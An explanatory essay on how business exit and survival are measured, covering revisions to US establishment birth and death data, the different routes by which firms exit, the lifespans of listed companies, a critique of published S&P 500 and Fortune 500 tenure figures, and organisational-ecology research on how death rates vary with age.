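Revisions are usually small, but they can change a published rate. In July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1,388,000 jobs lost at establishments that had closed in the first quarter of 2025. By October it had revised the number to 1,406,000 and the rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. The Bureau also reissued its April 2026 release two months later to correct an error in the number of jobs lost to establishment deaths.

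The latest year is the least reliable in the annual series as well. Newman and Fikri, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, explain that businesses often close quietly and remain in the administrative records for some time. A sudden change in the final year of a chart may therefore disappear in the next edition of the data.

### The long decline and the rise since 2020

Before the pandemic, American business had been getting less dynamic for decades. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda showed with Census data that new firms had made up a shrinking share of all firms since the 1980s. Job reallocation, the sum of jobs gained and lost as a share of employment, fell as well. Exit rates declined much less than entry rates. The limit that the exit rate sets on selection therefore changed little, but incumbents faced fewer new challengers. (Firms also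 became less responsive to differences in productivity, which may matter more.)

Then applications to start a business surged. An application is only a request for a tax number, and many applicants never hire anyone. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) counts an application as an employer business when it first leads to a payroll tax bill. *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic* (Decker and Haltiwanger, 2023) found that the surge did lead to more new employers, and that the industries and places with the most extra applications also had large increases in actual entry.

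Deaths followed after about a year. These totals add up the quarterly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Year | Establishment births | Establishment deaths | Births minus deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,038,000 | 925,000 | 113,000 |
| 2020 | 1,069,000 | 1,015,000 | 54,000 |
| 2021 | 1,398,000 | 935,000 | 463,000 |
| 2022 | 1,407,000 | 1,160,000 | 247,000 |
| 2023 | 1,307,000 | 1,202,000 | 105,000 |
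| 2024 | 1,291,000 | 1,225,000 | 66,000 |

Births rose by about a third between 2019 and 2021. Deaths hardly changed at first, but by 2024 they were also about a third above their 2019 level. Newman and Fikri found a similar pattern in the Census data on firms, where a rise in closures offset almost all of the pandemic-era rise in startups. New businesses die often, so a wave of births leads to a wave of deaths even if every business faces the same risk as before. The rise in deaths is therefore not evidence that markets became harsher.

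Some of the growth may also come from how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts establishments. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *New U.S. Business Establishments*, linked BLS records to the Census Bureau's to find out why the BLS total had grown so much faster since the 1990s. By 2023 the BLS total was higher by about 1.6 million establishments. A large and growing number of employers who provide services to elderly and disabled people appear only in the BLS data, which also list more establishments for many firms. The gap has been widening since the 1990s, so it cannot easily explain a jump of a third in two years, but it makes longer comparisons of the numbers of births and deaths doubtful.

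New establishments are also small, with an average of 3.5 employees in 2016 and 3.0 in the year to March 2026. Americans open and close more businesses than they did before the pandemic, but job reallocation (jobs created plus jobs lost) fell slightly, from an average of 12.0% of employment per quarter in 2016 to 11.4% in the year to March 2026.

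## Sorting exits into bankruptcy, closure and acquisition

Official death rates count both a bankrupt retailer and a dentist who retires and closes her practice, and research on the lifespans of listed companies often counts takeovers as deaths too. The exit rate can therefore be high even when very few firms fail.

### The three routes

*Financial Distress and Firm Exit* (Balcaen, Buyze and Ooghe, 2009) describes what happens in each type of exit. In a bankruptcy, court-appointed officials sell the firm's assets and divide the proceeds. Creditors usually recover only part of their money, shareholders usually get nothing, and the business normally stops for good. In a voluntary closure, the shareholders decide to sell the assets, pay off the debts and keep whatever is left. An acquisition or merger ends the firm as a legal entity without liquidation, and the buyer often takes on its debts.

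Bankruptcy is the type of exit closest to failure, but a sound firm may file to get rid of old debts, and a flood can bankrupt a well-run one. Some firms also keep trading after bankruptcy.

A voluntary closure is harder to interpret, because it makes sense whenever the assets would sell separately for more than the business is worth as a going concern. Suppose a garage earns $40,000 a year on top of a normal wage for its owner, and a developer offers her $2 million for the land. At an interest rate of 3%, the proceeds would earn $60,000 a year, so she should close even if hers is the best-run garage in town.

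Acquisitions are the most varied type of exit. A buyer may pay a high price for a successful product, or take over a firm that was a few weeks from insolvency.

### Owners who called their closed business a success

In 1996, the US Census Bureau sampled 78,147 businesses that had existed in 1992 for its Characteristics of Business Owners survey. If a business had since closed, the Bureau asked the owner whether it had been successful or unsuccessful when they decided to close it. Among the businesses with usable answers, 3,009 had started between 1989 and 1992 and closed by 1996. Of their owners, 893, or about 30%, called the business successful.

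Among businesses that had closed, owners called 41% of those started without capital successful, compared with 37% of those with owners under 35 and only 14% of those in retail. Businesses with young owners or no starting capital were also more likely to close. Young owners may have had better job offers, and a business that needed no capital may have been meant to last for a single contract. Owners who had started a business for personal reasons, such as wanting to be their own boss, closed less often than others, but only 22% of those who closed called the business successful. They may have enjoyed the work enough to keep going until the money ran out.

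The 30% is probably too high, because only about 60% of owners responded and those whose businesses had closed were harder to find. If half the owners of closed businesses did not reply, and only one in ten of those would have answered "successful", the true share would be 20%. The survey also left out the type of corporation that most large US companies use, and roughly nine in ten of the new businesses had no employees. Among the few closed businesses with employees, though, the share was similar, at 27%.

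*Death is not a success* objects to this whole line of research, arguing that most exits are unsuccessful and that scholars of entrepreneurship repackage failures as successes by pointing to voluntary closures or to the lessons founders learn. The survey is consistent with the first claim, since 70% of the owners called their closed business unsuccessful. But an owner's verdict is a poor guide to selection, because it depends on what the owner wanted as well as on how productive the business was. An ambitious founder may be disappointed by a business that would have satisfied someone who wanted a few years of independence.

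### What decides the route

Firms in financial trouble often exit without going to court. Balcaen, Manigart and colleagues studied 6,118 Belgian firms that exited after a period of distress (*Firm exit after distress*, 2012). Of these, 41% went through a court procedure, mainly bankruptcy. Another 44% closed voluntarily, and 14% were acquired, merged or split up. Counting only bankruptcies would therefore miss more than half of these exits.

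The firms exited between 1998 and 2000, were at least five years old and were mostly small or medium-sized. The study counted a firm as distressed if its annual accounts showed a loss from normal business after interest and taxes. This definition is rather loose, and some of the firms may have had only one bad year. The sample leaves out firms that exited without any sign of distress, so the three percentages do not apply to Belgian exits in general.

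Balcaen and colleagues model exit in two stages. The first separates firms that were forced out from those that left voluntarily. Firms were more likely to leave voluntarily if they had more cash, less debt, links to a larger business group or no secured loans. The second stage divides the voluntary exits into closures and acquisitions. Firms were more likely to close than to be acquired if they had more cash or more secured debt, were smaller, or were outside a group. Secured debt probably matters because banks lend against assets that are easy to resell, such as buildings, and a firm with such assets can raise a good price by selling them separately. Larger firms find buyers more easily, partly because outsiders know more about them.

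How a firm exits therefore depends heavily on how it was financed. If two bakeries are equally unproductive, the one with a large bank loan may go bankrupt while the one without debts closes without a bankruptcy filing. Researchers who counted only bankruptcies might conclude that the market had selected against low productivity when it had mostly selected against debt.

Schary (1991), in *The Probability of Exit*, found an even weaker link between exit route and performance. She modelled merger, voluntary liquidation and bankruptcy separately for cotton textile firms and found that the form of exit was unrelated to profitability. Information about the firms alone was not enough to predict every form of exit. The study covers only one industry, but its result makes it risky to assume that bankrupt firms performed worst and acquired firms best.

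It is safer to record both how a firm exited and how well it was doing at the time. *Reconceptualizing entrepreneurial exit* (Wennberg, Wiklund and colleagues, 2010) followed 1,735 new Swedish ventures for eight years. It separated sales from liquidations, and divided each into exits from distress and exits from good performance. Founders in the four groups differed substantially in age, education and experience, and in whether they had an outside job or had put more money into the firm. The researchers think this explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies. For example, if experience made founders more likely to sell at a profit but less likely to close at a loss, a study that pooled all exits might find that experience made no difference to whether founders exited.

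### How listed companies disappear

Among listed companies, acquisitions far outnumber bankruptcies. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Its data come from Compustat, a database of company accounts. A company's birth is the first year it reported sales there, and its death is the year it stopped. A company founded in 1900 that entered the database in 1980 therefore counts as born in 1980.

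About a quarter of the companies were already in the data in 1950 or still there in 2009, so their full lifespans are unknown. Statisticians call such records censored. Daepp and colleagues first left them out and estimated a half-life of 7.0 years. That estimate is too short because it excludes many of the companies that lasted longest. It took almost 12 years for half of the companies that entered in 1975 to disappear.

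One way to include censored companies is to divide the number of deaths by the total number of years all the companies were observed. A company still alive in 2009 adds years but no death. Assuming the exit rate is the same at every age, this gives a rate of 5.8% a year and a half-life of 11.9 years.

The Kaplan–Meier method does not need that assumption. For each year of age, it takes the N companies under observation and the D that exit, and multiplies the yearly survival rates:

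share surviving t years = (1 − D₁/N₁) × (1 − D₂/N₂) × … × (1 − Dₜ/Nₜ)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies exit in their first year. Another 50 entered so recently that the data end before their second year. That leaves 900, of which 54 exit in their second year. The share surviving two years is 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3%. The 50 recent companies count in the first year and then drop out of the calculation without being counted as exits. With the real data, this method gives a half-life of 10.5 years, and the closely related Nelson–Aalen method gives 10.8.

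Daepp and colleagues conclude that the half-life of a listed company is about ten years, whatever its sector, and that the exit rate hardly changes with age, measured from when the company entered the database. Somewhat fewer companies exit in their first few years than if the rate were constant, perhaps because going public brings in cash. Companies that were larger at entry last longer. The exit rate seems to fall among the oldest companies. The curve fitted to the Kaplan–Meier estimates levels off with 7.5% of companies surviving, which implies an exit rate of 6.8% a year at the start, 5.5% after 20 years and 2.9% after 40.

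Hardly any companies die in the first 20 years of the database, which suggests that it left out companies that had already failed. But when the researchers used only the years from 1975, their half-life estimates changed by less than two years. British figures are similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived for 70 years from 1948, which corresponds to an average exit rate of 6.1% a year and a half-life of 11 years.

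Extrapolating such rates over centuries is much less reliable. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies each faced an exit rate of about 0.1 a year, about 4,500 would survive for 100 years and none for 200. With their other estimate, 0.058, the same formula gives about 300,000 survivors after 100 years and 900 after 200.

The causes of death matter more for selection than the exact half-life:

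| Recorded cause of exit, 1950–2009 | Share of exits |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken private | 2.8% |
| Reverse acquisition, leveraged buyout or new format | 1.2% |

There were ten mergers or acquisitions for every bankruptcy. If companies had exited only through bankruptcy and liquidation, at the same rate, half of them would have been gone after about 130 years instead of ten. The 130-year figure may be far too high, because the categories "other" and "no longer listed" could include many failures. If every exit in those two categories was a failure, failure alone would have removed half of the companies in about 20 years.

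Acquisitions are even more common among listed companies with links to Stanford University, most of them in technology. Lebret (2017), in *Startups and Stanford University*, identified 333 that were no longer listed. Of these, 279 had been acquired, 36 had stopped operating and 18 had gone private. But in his full sample of more than 5,000 firms, most of which never went public, about a third had closed and a quarter had been acquired. Prices were available for only 533 of the 1,419 acquisitions. The average was $173 million, but it does not show how many of the sales without a known price were rescues.

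### How acquisitions can reverse the result

Take an industry of 1,000 firms with an average productivity of 100, of which 100 exit in a year:

| Route | Firms | Average productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 20 | 80 |
| Voluntary closure | 40 | 95 |
| Acquisition | 40 | 120 |
| All exits | 100 | 102 |

If all 100 count as exits, the 900 survivors average 99.8 and the selection differential is −0.2, so the market appears to remove its better firms. If the acquired firms count as continuing businesses with unchanged productivity, only 60 firms exit, and their average is 90. The other 940 average 100.6, and the differential is +0.6.

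Counting acquisitions as exits exaggerates selection when buyers mostly rescue weak firms. If the 40 acquired firms had averaged 80 instead of 120, counting them as exits would have produced a differential of +1.6, of which 0.6 would have come from bankruptcies and closures. Data on listed companies can therefore hide or exaggerate selection, depending on which firms attract buyers. Acquisitions also matter more when firms are weighted by jobs, at least if the Belgian pattern holds elsewhere and larger firms are more likely to be sold than closed.

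The right calculation depends on what is supposed to be selected. Balcaen, Buyze and Ooghe point out that an acquisition keeps much of a firm's productive capacity in use. The buyer may retain the staff, products and routines that made the firm productive, in which case those traits have been inherited even though the firm has disappeared from the data. It therefore makes sense for a study of productivity to follow the business under its new owner and check whether its performance lasts.

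In a study of principals, acquired firms count as exits because their former owners no longer decide how the business is run. In the example, 100 owners leave the industry, and the 40 who sell have the most productive firms.

Unlike the 20 owners who go bankrupt, those 40 are also paid for their firms and can use the money to start or buy another. An owner with a controlling stake can turn down every offer, so a solvent family firm usually changes hands only if the family agrees. The managers of a company with thousands of small shareholders have no such veto, because a bidder can buy the shareholders' shares directly.

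## Reading the turnover of stock indices

The S&P 500 is an index of 500 large US companies, and its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, replaces some of them every year. A company can leave the index and go on trading for decades, so its time on the index, called its tenure, can be much shorter than its lifespan. In IMD's *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026), the economist John Kay treats the two as the same and writes that the average S&P 500 company "now lasts under 20 years". People who think that markets select hard among large firms often cite a fall in average tenure from 61 years in 1958 to less than 20 today. The 61 years can't be an observed average, because the index was only a year old in 1958.

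### Innosight's figures

Most of the published figures come from Innosight, a consulting firm that uses turnover in the index as a proxy for disruptive change. Value Investing World reposted the summary of the 2012 edition of its report, and Small Business Labs' *Declining Corporate Longevity* (2018) reports the 2018 figures. Figures from the latest edition are also misattributed, as in Praxis' *Companies dying young but centurions thriving*, which credits them to S&P.

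| Innosight edition | Tenure in the past | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61 years in 1958, 25 in 1980, 18 in 2012 | 75% of the index replaced by 2027 |
| 2016 | 33 years in 1965, 20 in 1990 | 14 years by 2026, about half the index replaced in ten years |
| 2018 | 33 years in 1964, 24 in 2016 | 12 years by 2027, nearly half the index replaced in ten years |
| 2021 | 30 to 35 years in the late 1970s | 15 to 20 years in the 2020s |

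The editions put tenure at 20 years in 1990, 18 in 2012 and 24 in 2016. Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index* gives just over 21 years for 2020. On these numbers, the whole decline happened before 1990. Tenure has since moved up and down without a clear trend, and the collapse appears only in the forecasts.

The claim is older than Innosight's reports. Richard Foster and Sarah Kaplan, then at the consulting firm McKinsey, made it in their 2001 book *Creative destruction*, whose title refers to new products or producers taking the markets of old ones. They wrote that companies on the first S&P index of the 1920s stayed there for an average of 65 years, while the "anticipated tenure" in 1998 was ten years. If the 1998 figure were right, tenure would have nearly doubled by 2012. Foster later gave different numbers, which Watson reports in *Why companies die*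 as 67 years for the 1920s and 15 for "today".

### How turnover becomes tenure

A hotel with 500 rooms that is always full and takes in 25 new guests a day has an average stay of 20 days. The same sum works for an index:

average tenure = number of members / number of replacements per year

A tenure of 61 years therefore means about eight replacements a year, and 33 years means about 15. According to Siegel and Schwartz (2006), *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies*, the 500-stock index began on 1 March 1957 and its 90-stock predecessor in 1926. In 1958, then, no company could have had a tenure of more than 32 years, even counting its time on the earlier index. The 61 years must be a projection of how long members would stay if turnover remained as low as it was then.

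The 65-year figure for the original list also looks like a projection. Only 72 years passed between 1926 and 1998, so an observed figure that high would have required nearly all of the 90 companies to stay on the list for almost the entire period. Projecting from a turnover of one or two companies a year in the early decades would produce the same number.

Such projections vary greatly with the year used. S&P added 60 companies in 1976, which implies a tenure of eight years, and eight companies in 1977, which implies 62. The difference mostly reflects S&P's selection policy rather than a change in the stability of American business. Forty of the companies added in 1976 were financial firms, which S&P admitted as a group. It had left out banks for years, partly because it could not get timely prices for most bank shares. Foster's chart smooths out such jumps with a seven-year average, but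 that doesn't help when turnover stays high or low for a decade.

### The current rate and the forecasts

Two analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs have published turnover rates. David Kostin found that 36% of members changed over an average ten-year period since 1980, as reported by Ro (2024), in *The S&P 500 experiences a ton of turnover*. In a note of January 2026, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance carried in a post, Ben Snider put the average at 20% every five years, with a chart going back to 1985. The two figures agree exactly. If 80% of members remain after five years, 80% of those, or 64% of the original group, remain after ten. The annual rate is

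1 − 0.8^(1/5) = 4.4%

and the mean tenure is about 22 years. Snider's data show steady turnover over the decades, yet MEXC's *S&P 500 sees declining company stability with average tenure under 20 years* ran the same text under a headline about decline.

Preston (2025), in *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant*, counts nearly 800 changes between 1995 and June 2025. That is about 26 a year, which implies an average tenure of about 19 years. This rate is higher than Goldman's, at least partly because Goldman compares two lists five years apart and so misses any company that joined and left in between.

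| Basis | Changes per year | Tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and Schwartz, additions from 1957 to 2003 | 20 | 25 years |
| Goldman Sachs, averages since the 1980s | 22 | 22 years |
| Preston, changes from 1995 to 2025 | 26 | 19 years |
| Innosight's 2016 forecast for 2026 | 36 | 14 years |
| Innosight's 2018 forecast for 2027 | 42 | 12 years |

Turnover seems to have risen somewhat since the early decades. The increase from 20 to 26 changes a year is probably slightly overstated, because Siegel and Schwartz did not count a company formed by the merger of two members as an addition.

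People have started to treat the forecasts as data. A chart by the investment firm Apollo, *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining*, runs from 61 years in 1958 to 15 in 2026. It lists only Innosight briefings as data sources, the latest from 2021, so the value for 2026 must be a forecast made at least five years earlier. An average tenure of 15 years would require about 33 changes to the index a year. Breakingviews' *Rare S&P 500 stasis reflects key investing tenet* (2025) puts the average at 25 changes a year, and S&P made none at its quarterly update in June 2025.

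Innosight's 2012 forecast that 75% of the index would be replaced by 2027 can also soon be checked. At Goldman's rate, 49% of the 2012 members will have left after 15 years, and at Preston's rate about 55%. Reaching 75% would have taken 46 changes a year. The forecast doesn't match Innosight's own figure for 2012 either, since a tenure of 18 years implies a loss of 57%. The 75% may come from adding up the changes, since 25 a year for 15 years makes 375, or 75% of 500. But some of those changes remove companies that joined after 2012 rather than original members. IMD's *Why you will probably live longer than most big companies* presents the forecast as a prediction by McKinsey that 75% of the companies "will have disappeared".

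### Why companies leave the index

Preston attributes about 70% of deletions since 1995 to corporate events such as mergers. *Companies Dying Faster* (2013), a reply to Foster from S&P Dow Jones Indices, attributes about two-thirds of exits to mergers and acquisitions alone and notes that the buyer was usually also in the index. When Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, for example, one name left the index, but Mobil's oil business stayed in it as part of Exxon Mobil. S&P has to replace the company that leaves, so a merger between two healthy members shortens the calculated tenure as much as a bankruptcy does.

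Other corporate events include spin-offs, restructurings and, as S&P Dow Jones Indices noted in 2023, the federal deposit insurer's takeovers of banks. The bank takeovers reflect real failures, but a spin-off can push out a company that hasn't failed. If a member splits in two and both halves stay in the index, a third company has to leave to make room, although nothing has happened to it.

A committee decides on the remaining changes and has a good deal of freedom. In June 2025 it passed over 27 companies that met the entry criteria, including the online car dealer Carvana. The criteria apply only to new members, as S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Higher Turnover Ahead For S&P 500?* (2020) explains, and the committee tries to keep turnover low. Many members could not have met the earnings requirement during the pandemic, but Preston shows that turnover in 2020, weighted by market value, was close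 to its long-term average. The committee can also raise turnover by changing the rules. In July 2002 it removed all foreign companies, including Unilever and Royal Dutch Petroleum, regardless of their performance.

A company can also grow and still fall below the index's minimum market value for new members. That minimum was about $6 billion when Innosight published its 2018 edition and $20.5 billion in June 2025. A company that doubled in value from $8 billion to $16 billion over those seven years would no longer qualify to join, though the committee might let it stay.

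*Corporate Longevity*, by Michael Mauboussin and his colleagues, has the best estimate of how many departures are failures (excerpted in The Acquirer's Multiple, 2020). It classifies about a third of removals as failures, meaning that the companies had poor shareholder returns and earned a below-average cash return on their investments. Applied to the rates above, this gives a failure rate of 1.5% to 1.8% a year. At that rate, half the members would fail within about 40 to 47 years.

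Mauboussin and colleagues also find that turnover moves reasonably closely with an index of innovation, but more closely with mergers. Both turnover and mergers come in waves, and the merger waves depend partly on share prices and on how easily buyers can raise money. A decade of high turnover may therefore reflect cheap credit as much as new technology. Mauboussin and colleagues find that turnover on the S&P 500 and the Fortune 500 is rising, though not dramatically, and that changes in the criteria for inclusion distort the figures.

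### The original companies of 1957

If companies left the index because they were failing, an investor who bought the original 500 and never updated the list should have done badly. Foster and Kaplan wrote that the index would have performed considerably worse without the new companies. Siegel and Schwartz tested this with returns from March 1957 to the end of 2003.

Only 125 of the original 500 companies were still intact by then. Of these, 94 were in the index, 26 traded outside it and five were in bankruptcy proceedings. Another 30 had gone bankrupt or passed into state ownership, and 74 had gone private. The remaining 270 or so had merged into other companies. About 7% of the original companies failed outright over nearly 47 years, including the five in bankruptcy proceedings.

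Siegel and Schwartz calculated the returns of a hypothetical investor who bought all 500 original companies in proportion to their market value and kept every share received in a merger or spin-off. When a company went private, the investor put the cash into an index fund. This portfolio earned 11.40% a year, compared with 10.85% for the updated index, and its returns varied less. A thousand dollars would have grown to about $157,000 instead of $125,000. The original companies also beat the updated index in nine of the ten sectors.

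Some of the best returns came from companies that had left the index. Thatcher Glass merged with Rexall Drug in 1966 and, after further mergers, became part of the tobacco company Philip Morris in 1988. Its shareholders earned 18.4% a year, the second-highest return of any original member, but a tenure statistic counts the company only as a departure.

Siegel and Schwartz think Foster and Kaplan confused market value with investors' returns. The total value of the companies on the index grew by 9.13% a year. The value of the original companies grew by only 6.44%, but that figure compares all 500 in 1957 with the 125 left in 2003, so every merger and buyout counts as a loss. It also leaves out dividends. The shareholders of those 125 earned a higher return than the index.

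The newcomers' lower returns don't prove that they were worse businesses. S&P often added companies when their industry was in fashion and their shares were expensive. It added 36 technology companies in 1999 and 2000, and two-thirds of them later did worse than their sector. In the 1990s, a company's shares also rose by an average of 8.5% between the announcement that it would join the index and the day it joined, because index funds had to buy them. Mauboussin and colleagues found that buying the removed stocks that still traded and betting against the added ones would have made money. A share's return depends on how the company does compared with what investors expected, so a productive company can be a poor investment if investors already know how good it is. The returns do undermine the idea that a company removed from the index is doomed.

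### The Fortune 500

*Fortune* magazine ranks US companies by sales, so its list does not depend on share prices or a committee's judgement. The Foundation for Economic Education's *Only 53 US Companies Have Been on the Fortune 500 since 1955* (2018) attributes the list's high turnover to creative destruction and treats it as a positive sign.

Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk point out in *Destructing the Creative Destruction Myth* (Mind Matters, 2021) that the average age of the top 100 companies rose from 63 years in 1955 to 100 in 2020. It should have fallen if startups were replacing old companies. Smith and Funk attribute the turnover to mergers, foreign competition and the economy's shift from manufacturing to services. Manufacturing, mining and oil companies fell from 94 of the top 100 to 29, while finance and insurance companies rose from none to 22.

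But part of that shift comes from a change in *Fortune*'s rules. Stangler and Arbesman (2012), in *What Does Fortune 500 Turnover Mean?*, explain that the list covered only industrial firms until 1993, so Wells Fargo, a bank founded in 1852, could not have appeared on the 1955 list however large it was. Median turnover was 29 companies a year under the old rules and 39 a year from 1995 to 2011. By the formula above, tenure fell from 17 years to 13, but the later list also included non-industrial firms.

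Repeated entries also inflate turnover. Stangler and Arbesman found 248 companies that had come and gone twice, and one that had dropped off the list 14 times. The 2018 list included 53 of the 1955 companies. At these rates of turnover, fewer than ten would have remained if every company had faced the same risk of leaving each year and none had returned. Much of the turnover probably consists of companies near the bottom moving on and off the list, while those near the top stay much longer than the calculated tenure.

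The result also depends on how long the list is. In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) found that 21% of the 500 industrial companies of 1955 were among the top 1,000 in 2018, about twice the share still in the top 500. Another 21% survived as parts of companies that had acquired them, although some of these acquisitions were rescues or bankruptcy sales.

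Ma and colleagues also found that the median age of the largest industrial companies rose from about 30 years in 1917 to about 60 in 1955 and about 100 in 2018, because firms born between 1880 and 1920 dominate all three lists. Large industrial companies still lose their positions, but often to others from the same generation. Of the 137 industrial companies on the 2018 list that were born in those years, only 50 ranked among the 388 largest in 1955. Most of the others were "late bloomers" that took decades to reach the top. Retail and wholesale have no dominant generation. The average age of their largest companies has stayed between 60 and 70 years, as newer firms replaced older ones.

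### From turnover to selection

Index turnover provides neither the exit rate nor the trait gap needed to calculate a selection differential. Most companies that leave an index have merged or have shrunk relative to others, and membership depends largely on market value (or sales, for the Fortune 500). Companies dropped for being too small are smaller than the rest by definition, but they are not necessarily less productive.

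Turnover is more useful as a measure of how fast the ranking of large companies changes, which is closer to selection through growth than to selection through exit. It also gives a rough upper limit on how often mergers and similar events change who controls large companies. If 70% of 26 departures a year involve a corporate event, that is about 18 companies, or 3.6% of the index. Some of these are spin-offs and restructurings, so the true number of changes in control is lower. Companies that leave only because of their size are not counted, since they keep their shareholders.

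Studies of all listed companies give better evidence that markets have become harsher, because they record whether a company is still listed at all. BCG's *Competing on the Rate of Learning* reports that almost a tenth of public companies fail each year, four times the rate in 1965. BCG Henderson Institute's *Die Another Day* (2015) found higher mortality among companies of every size and age. Part of the overall increase came from the stock market booms of the 1980s and 1990s, which brought in many small, young companies with a risk of failure more than 25% above the average. That can't explain why the exit rate of the largest companies also rose. An increase in takeovers might, since Daepp and colleagues counted ten mergers or acquisitions for every bankruptcy among listed companies.

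## Reading how death rates vary with age, size and crowding

Organisational ecology is a research programme in sociology that studies organisations roughly as biologists study animal populations. Researchers take one kind of organisation, such as breweries or newspapers, try to list every one that ever existed, and work out what raises or lowers founding and death rates. Hannan and Freeman proposed this approach in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) as an alternative to the dominant view that organisations adapt to their surroundings. Carroll (1984) credits their article with much of the field's shift towards theories that emphasise competition and do not assume that populations are in balance.

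Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, summarise the central claim that organisations find it hard to change, so populations change mainly because some organisations die and new ones replace them. If this is right, selection explains most of the change in populations and adaptation explains little. Much of the evidence comes from how death rates vary with age, but several quite different processes can produce the same pattern.

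### The liability of newness

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations are more likely to fail than old ones, a pattern he called the liability of newness. The people in a new organisation are often strangers who have to learn their jobs and how to work together. They also have to win customers from rivals those customers already know. Both problems ease with time, so the death rate should fall with age.

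John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested this in 1983 on American labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. They used life tables, which show the share of organisations that die at each age, and a curve of the form

death rate at age t = floor + extra × e^(−ct)

For example, with a floor of 5%, an extra risk of 15% and c = 0.3, the rate would be 20% at founding, 8.3% after five years and 5.7% after ten. They found a liability of newness in all three populations, even after controlling for size, but the pattern differed between organisations that dissolved and those that merged with others.

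Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years*, followed the US establishments born in each year from 1977 to 2011 through their first five years. Death rates generally fell with age, though in some years they may have risen during the first few months. Of the establishments born in 2011, 19.3% died in their first year, and 10.2% of those still open after four years died in their fifth.

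Official records miss the earliest failures, because a business usually appears in them only when it registers or hires someone. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, therefore followed 1,030 American start-ups from the founders' first steps. The risk of giving up was about 3% a month at the start (the article gives both 3.1% and 2.6%) and 1.5% by the 40th month, or roughly 30% and 17% a year. These early deaths are weak evidence of how markets select among firms, because a founder who gives up before making a sale hasn't yet taken business from anyone.

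### Why selection might favour rigid organisations

In 1984, Hannan and Freeman gave their own explanation of why older organisations are less likely to die. Customers and lenders prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions. To do this, an organisation must reproduce its roles and procedures from day to day, which becomes easier with age as staff learn their jobs and relationships with outsiders settle. But the habits that make an organisation reliable also make it hard to change. By favouring reliability, selection therefore also favours structural inertia, an organisation's inability to change its core features (its mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy) as fast as its surroundings change.

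On this account, selection produces inertia, so the theory does not have to assume it. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived this formally and showed that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population. The selection is stronger where an organisation's parts depend on each other in many ways and its members cannot see how the parts fit together. But this is a theorem, and it applies to real firms only if changing their core features is in fact dangerous.

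Hannan and Freeman predicted that changing a core feature makes an organisation vulnerable again, as if it were new. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett found this pattern in 1993 among 1,011 Finnish newspapers from 1771 to 1963. A major change raised the risk of failure immediately, and the effect faded with time. In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991), Kelly and Amburgey studied US airlines from 1962 to 1985 and did not find that core changes made failure more likely. Heather Haveman found in 1992 that change could improve the survival of Californian savings and loan associations, provided that it followed an upheaval in the industry and built on what the association already did well.

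Barnett and Carroll reviewed this research in 1995 and separated the effect of going through a change from the effect of being different afterwards. Suppose weekly newspapers die at 6% a year and dailies at 4%. A weekly that becomes a daily faces an extra risk of 5 percentage points in the first year, which halves every year after that. The extra risk adds up to nearly 10 points over five years, which roughly cancels the reduction in risk from the lower death rate of dailies over the same period. The change would therefore look harmful in a two-year study but beneficial in a 20-year one.

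Organisations in trouble are also more likely to attempt drastic changes, so some of those that died after a change would probably have died anyway. The evidence supports the claim that core changes can be risky for a while, but not the stronger claim that organisations change so little that an industry can be transformed only by new organisations replacing old ones.

### Adolescence, senescence and obsolescence

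Researchers have also proposed other ways in which age could affect the death rate:

| Pattern | Death rate as a firm ages | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liability of newness | Falls | Roles, routines and customer relationships take time to build |
| Liability of adolescence | Rises, then falls | Starting resources keep a new firm going for a while |
| Liability of senescence | Rises | The firm becomes less agile |
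| Liability of obsolescence | Rises | The market moves away from what the firm is good at |
| No effect of age | Stays constant | Firms of every age face the same risk |

Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler proposed the liability of adolescence in 1990, using records of about 171,000 West German businesses. Few founders close in the first months, because they still have some starting money and can't yet judge how the business is doing. According to Yang and Aldrich, the risk of closing in this study peaked at 1.8% a month, or about 20% a year. Yang and Aldrich found no such early rise in their own data. They think studies of registered firms start too late, after the firms have already survived the hardest part, which makes the first months on the register look unusually safe.

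In a 1994 study of credit unions in New York City from 1914 to 1990, David Barron, Elizabeth West and Hannan found evidence that death rates rise with age, and that old, small credit unions were especially likely to fail. Comparing organisations of the same size can reverse the apparent effect of age. Suppose small organisations die at 10% a year when young and 12% when old, while large ones die at 2% when young and 3% when old. If 90% of young organisations are small but only 30% of old ones are, the average death rate falls from 9.2% for young organisations to 5.7% for old ones, even though it rises with age in both size groups.

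Senescence and obsolescence both raise the death rate, but they have different causes. A typewriter company may be as well run as ever and still fail because people have stopped buying typewriters. *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, separates the two by distinguishing the age of a commune from the age of its design. It finds strong evidence that individual communes both matured and aged, and weaker evidence that their designs became obsolete. Communes differ greatly from commercial firms, but the study shows that age can have opposite effects on the same organisation.

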